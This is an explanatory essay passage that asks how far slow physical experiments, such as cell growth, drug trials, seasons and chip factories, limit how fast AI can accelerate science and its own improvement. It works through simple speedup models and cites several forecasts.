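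AI research also has slow steps, such as training a leading model, which can take three months or more. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a mathematical model of AI improving itself that includes the delay before an improvement in AI leads to better research. If, hypothetically, each round of research made AI 20% better, a three-month delay would allow four rounds a year and multiply quality by 1.2⁴ ≈ 2.1. A two-year delay would reduce the yearly gain to under 10%.

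Chips and power stations have delays of that longer kind. Chan and colleagues report, from limited data, that software alone couldn't produce runaway progress if research experiments need more computing power in proportion to the size of the leading models. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they do. So the time needed to build computers may well limit the pace of AI research, but that limit would have little to do with agents that mix chemicals or point telescopes. The first premise is much more plausible for an AI's knowledge of biology, where progress may depend on slow and noisy results from real cells.

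### Whether anyone can compress the time

Some bacteria divide every 20 minutes in good conditions, so one cell can become a billion after about 30 rounds of division, or ten hours. Human cells that divide once a day need a month. A laboratory that starts with a thousand cells instead of one saves ten of those days, but a faster computer doesn't make the cells divide sooner.

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, a former biologist who heads Anthropic, writes that experiments on cells can take days or weeks, animal experiments take months, and human ones often take years. He also argues that much of the slowness of drug trials comes from testing drugs that barely work. The replication formula in the second section supports him, because a drug with twice the effect needs only a quarter as many patients. He points out that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID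 in nine months and thinks two might have been enough. But a trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years, however good the drug is.

Seasons also limit how fast some experiments can go. Plant breeders can grow several generations of wheat a year under artificial light, but they have to grow a variety through a real winter to find out how it copes with one.

Some of the waiting in chemistry experiments has proved unnecessary. Automated flow reactors used to take a measurement only after the reaction had settled, which took 20 to 30 minutes for a ten-minute reaction, as Milad Abolhasani of NC State explains in AIChE's *Speeding Up “Self-Driving” Labs*. His group instead kept changing the conditions and measured continuously. The reactions ran no faster, but NC State reports that this method produced at least ten times as much data in the same period.

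### What faster thinking can save

Suppose a research cycle takes 100 hours, of which 60 are work at the bench and 40 are reading, planning and analysis. If AI makes the thinking *S* times faster, the whole cycle speeds up by

1 / (0.6 + 0.4/S)

With S at 10, the cycle takes 64 hours and the speedup is 1.56. Instant thinking would shorten the cycle by only four more hours, to 60, for a speedup of 100/60 ≈ 1.67.

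Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the law to science, but warns that the calculation is simplistic because it assumes each part's share of the work stays the same.

The 1.67 limit also assumes that the number of cycles stays the same. Suppose a project used to need ten cycles, or 1,000 hours, and better-chosen experiments reduce the number of cycles to four. With instant thinking, the project takes 4 × 60 = 240 hours, which is 4.2 times as fast. An agent that chooses better experiments can therefore exceed the limit on what faster thinking alone can achieve.

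### Ten benches instead of one

More benches help if the trials don't have to wait for each other. The table shows how long 100 trials of 60 hours each would take if the AI needed no time to think.

| How the trials depend on each other | 1 bench | 10 benches | 100 benches |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 6,000 hours | 600 hours | 60 hours |
| Ten rounds of ten, each round based on the last | 6,000 hours | 600 hours | 600 hours |
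| Every trial based on the last | 6,000 hours | 6,000 hours | 6,000 hours |

A lab can screen 100 known substances at the same time, but it has to run a synthesis in order when each step uses the product of the one before. Most campaigns fall in between, including the one by OpenAI and Ginkgo, which tested tens of thousands of recipes in six rounds over six months. A cell-free reaction usually finishes within a day, so the reactions can't account for most of the month that an average round took. Faster deliveries, preparation and handling could have shortened the campaign without changing the reactions.

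Spare benches can sometimes save time even when each trial depends on the last. If every trial has two possible results, and each result calls for a different next trial, the laboratory can run the first trial, both possible second trials and all four possible third trials at the same time. It then completes three steps in 60 hours on seven benches and discards four of the seven results. But the number of benches needed rises quickly, and ten steps at once would take 1,023. The method also fails if the next trial needs material from the last one, or if the result is something nobody foresaw.

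### Whether simulation can replace trials

A simulator can save bench time by discarding weak candidates. Suppose it rules out 90 of 100 candidates, with a 20% chance that the best is among them. Testing the remaining 10 on one bench takes 600 hours, compared with 6,000 for all 100. The time saved is often worth the risk of missing the best candidate.

The laboratory never tests the discarded candidates, however, so it doesn't find out when the simulator was wrong about them. DeBardeleben points out that the simulator's accuracy depends on measurements from the world. Simulation can therefore replace many trials in a well-measured field but very few in a new one, where the simulator gap may be large and nobody has the data to measure it. Amodei hopes that AI will develop better cell and animal models, or even simulations, that predict what a drug does in people. Checking those models would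 still take some human trials, but later drugs might need fewer.

### More ideas than anyone can test

Faster thinking also produces more ideas to test. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, Abolhasani's article "The Lab That Learns" (*Science*, 20 August 2026) describes algorithms that propose hypotheses and recipes faster than laboratories can test them, so promising possibilities pile up.

At PoLARIS's rate of 120 experiments in 12 hours, a laboratory running nonstop could test 240 recipes a day. If a language model proposed 1,000 recipes a day, 22,800 would be untested after 30 days. Adding a second model that proposed recipes at the same rate would raise the backlog to 52,800, but the laboratory would still have tested only 7,200.

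Abolhasani proposes connecting laboratories so that they learn from each other's results and repeat fewer experiments. Suppose ten laboratories run 100 trials each, and a fifth of the 1,000 trials unknowingly repeat work done elsewhere. Sharing results would free up to 200 trials, though some repeats are worth keeping as checks. This gain is useful but small compared with the backlog. Sharing failed trials could help more, because laboratories seldom publish them and a surrogate model can learn from them. The records would have to include the conditions of each failure, since the same recipe may fail on one machine and work on another.

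Someone also has to choose which ideas to test. DeBardeleben warns that all the proposals on a list may look plausible but rest on the same mistaken assumption, and recommends reserving some capacity for experiments that could overturn that assumption. Even mathematics has a backlog of unchecked results. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from a model that had worked on about 4,000 open problems. Software has checked many of the proofs, but mathematicians now have to review the rest, which may contain errors.

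### How much acceleration to expect

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) makes the strongest version of the claim that slow experiments limit the pace of AI, and applies it even to superintelligent systems. If tests were cheap and fast, an AI could try everything and would hardly need to be clever. But in the physical world, decisive tests are slow and expensive, and discoveries build on earlier ones, which limits how much parallel work can help. Amodei gives the example of particle physics, where researchers have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Greater intelligence might mainly help them build a bigger accelerator sooner.

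This shows that there is a limit but not where it lies. For biology, Amodei guesses that powerful AI could produce 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He argues that a few discoveries drive most of the field's progress and that many of them could have come sooner. Biologists knew about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Many such discoveries are also independent, so AI could pursue them in parallel. But he very much doubts that AI could produce a century of progress in one year, because too many slow experiments would have to work the first time. He acknowledges that his figures are guesses, and he runs a company that sells AI.

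*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) derives a figure similar to Amodei's from Amdahl's law. If 90% of scientific work is routine and AI makes it instant, the maximum speedup is tenfold. But the 90% is an assumption, and the remaining 10% is the work of having new insights, not the time that experiments take. The similarity is therefore weak evidence that slow experiments limit the pace of AI.

By contrast, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) judges a century of technological progress within a decade more likely than not, even allowing for physical experiments and equipment. A simple model suggests that this would take about 1,000 times as much research effort by AI, which the paper raises to 10,000 times to be conservative. This assumes that enough extra thinking can make up for slow experiments. That may be true when better thinking reduces the number of trials, but no amount of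 faster thinking could make up for the slow experiments in the 100-hour cycle.

Amodei and the paper thus expect similar progress over a decade. Both forecasts are compatible with slow experiments keeping science from going even faster, but neither supports relying on them to keep change gradual.

### Where the brake applies

| Kind of progress | What sets the pace | Effect of slow physical processes |
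|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and much software | Computing and checking | Very little |
| Better ways to train AI | Training runs and the supply of chips | Uncertain, and unrelated to laboratory experiments |
| Chips and electricity | Factories and construction | Strong |
| Materials made in small, standard samples | Handling and measurement | Weak, because trials are short and easy to run in parallel |
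| Drugs and crops | Bodies and seasons | Strong |
| Knowledge of rare events, such as nearby supernovae | Waiting for one to happen | Very strong, because no laboratory can make one |

This pattern weakens the safety benefit that Silver and Sutton hope for. The time that physical processes take limits software least, including much of the software that makes AI more capable, and it does more to slow some of the protections people would need. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus copies itself and spreads, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person.
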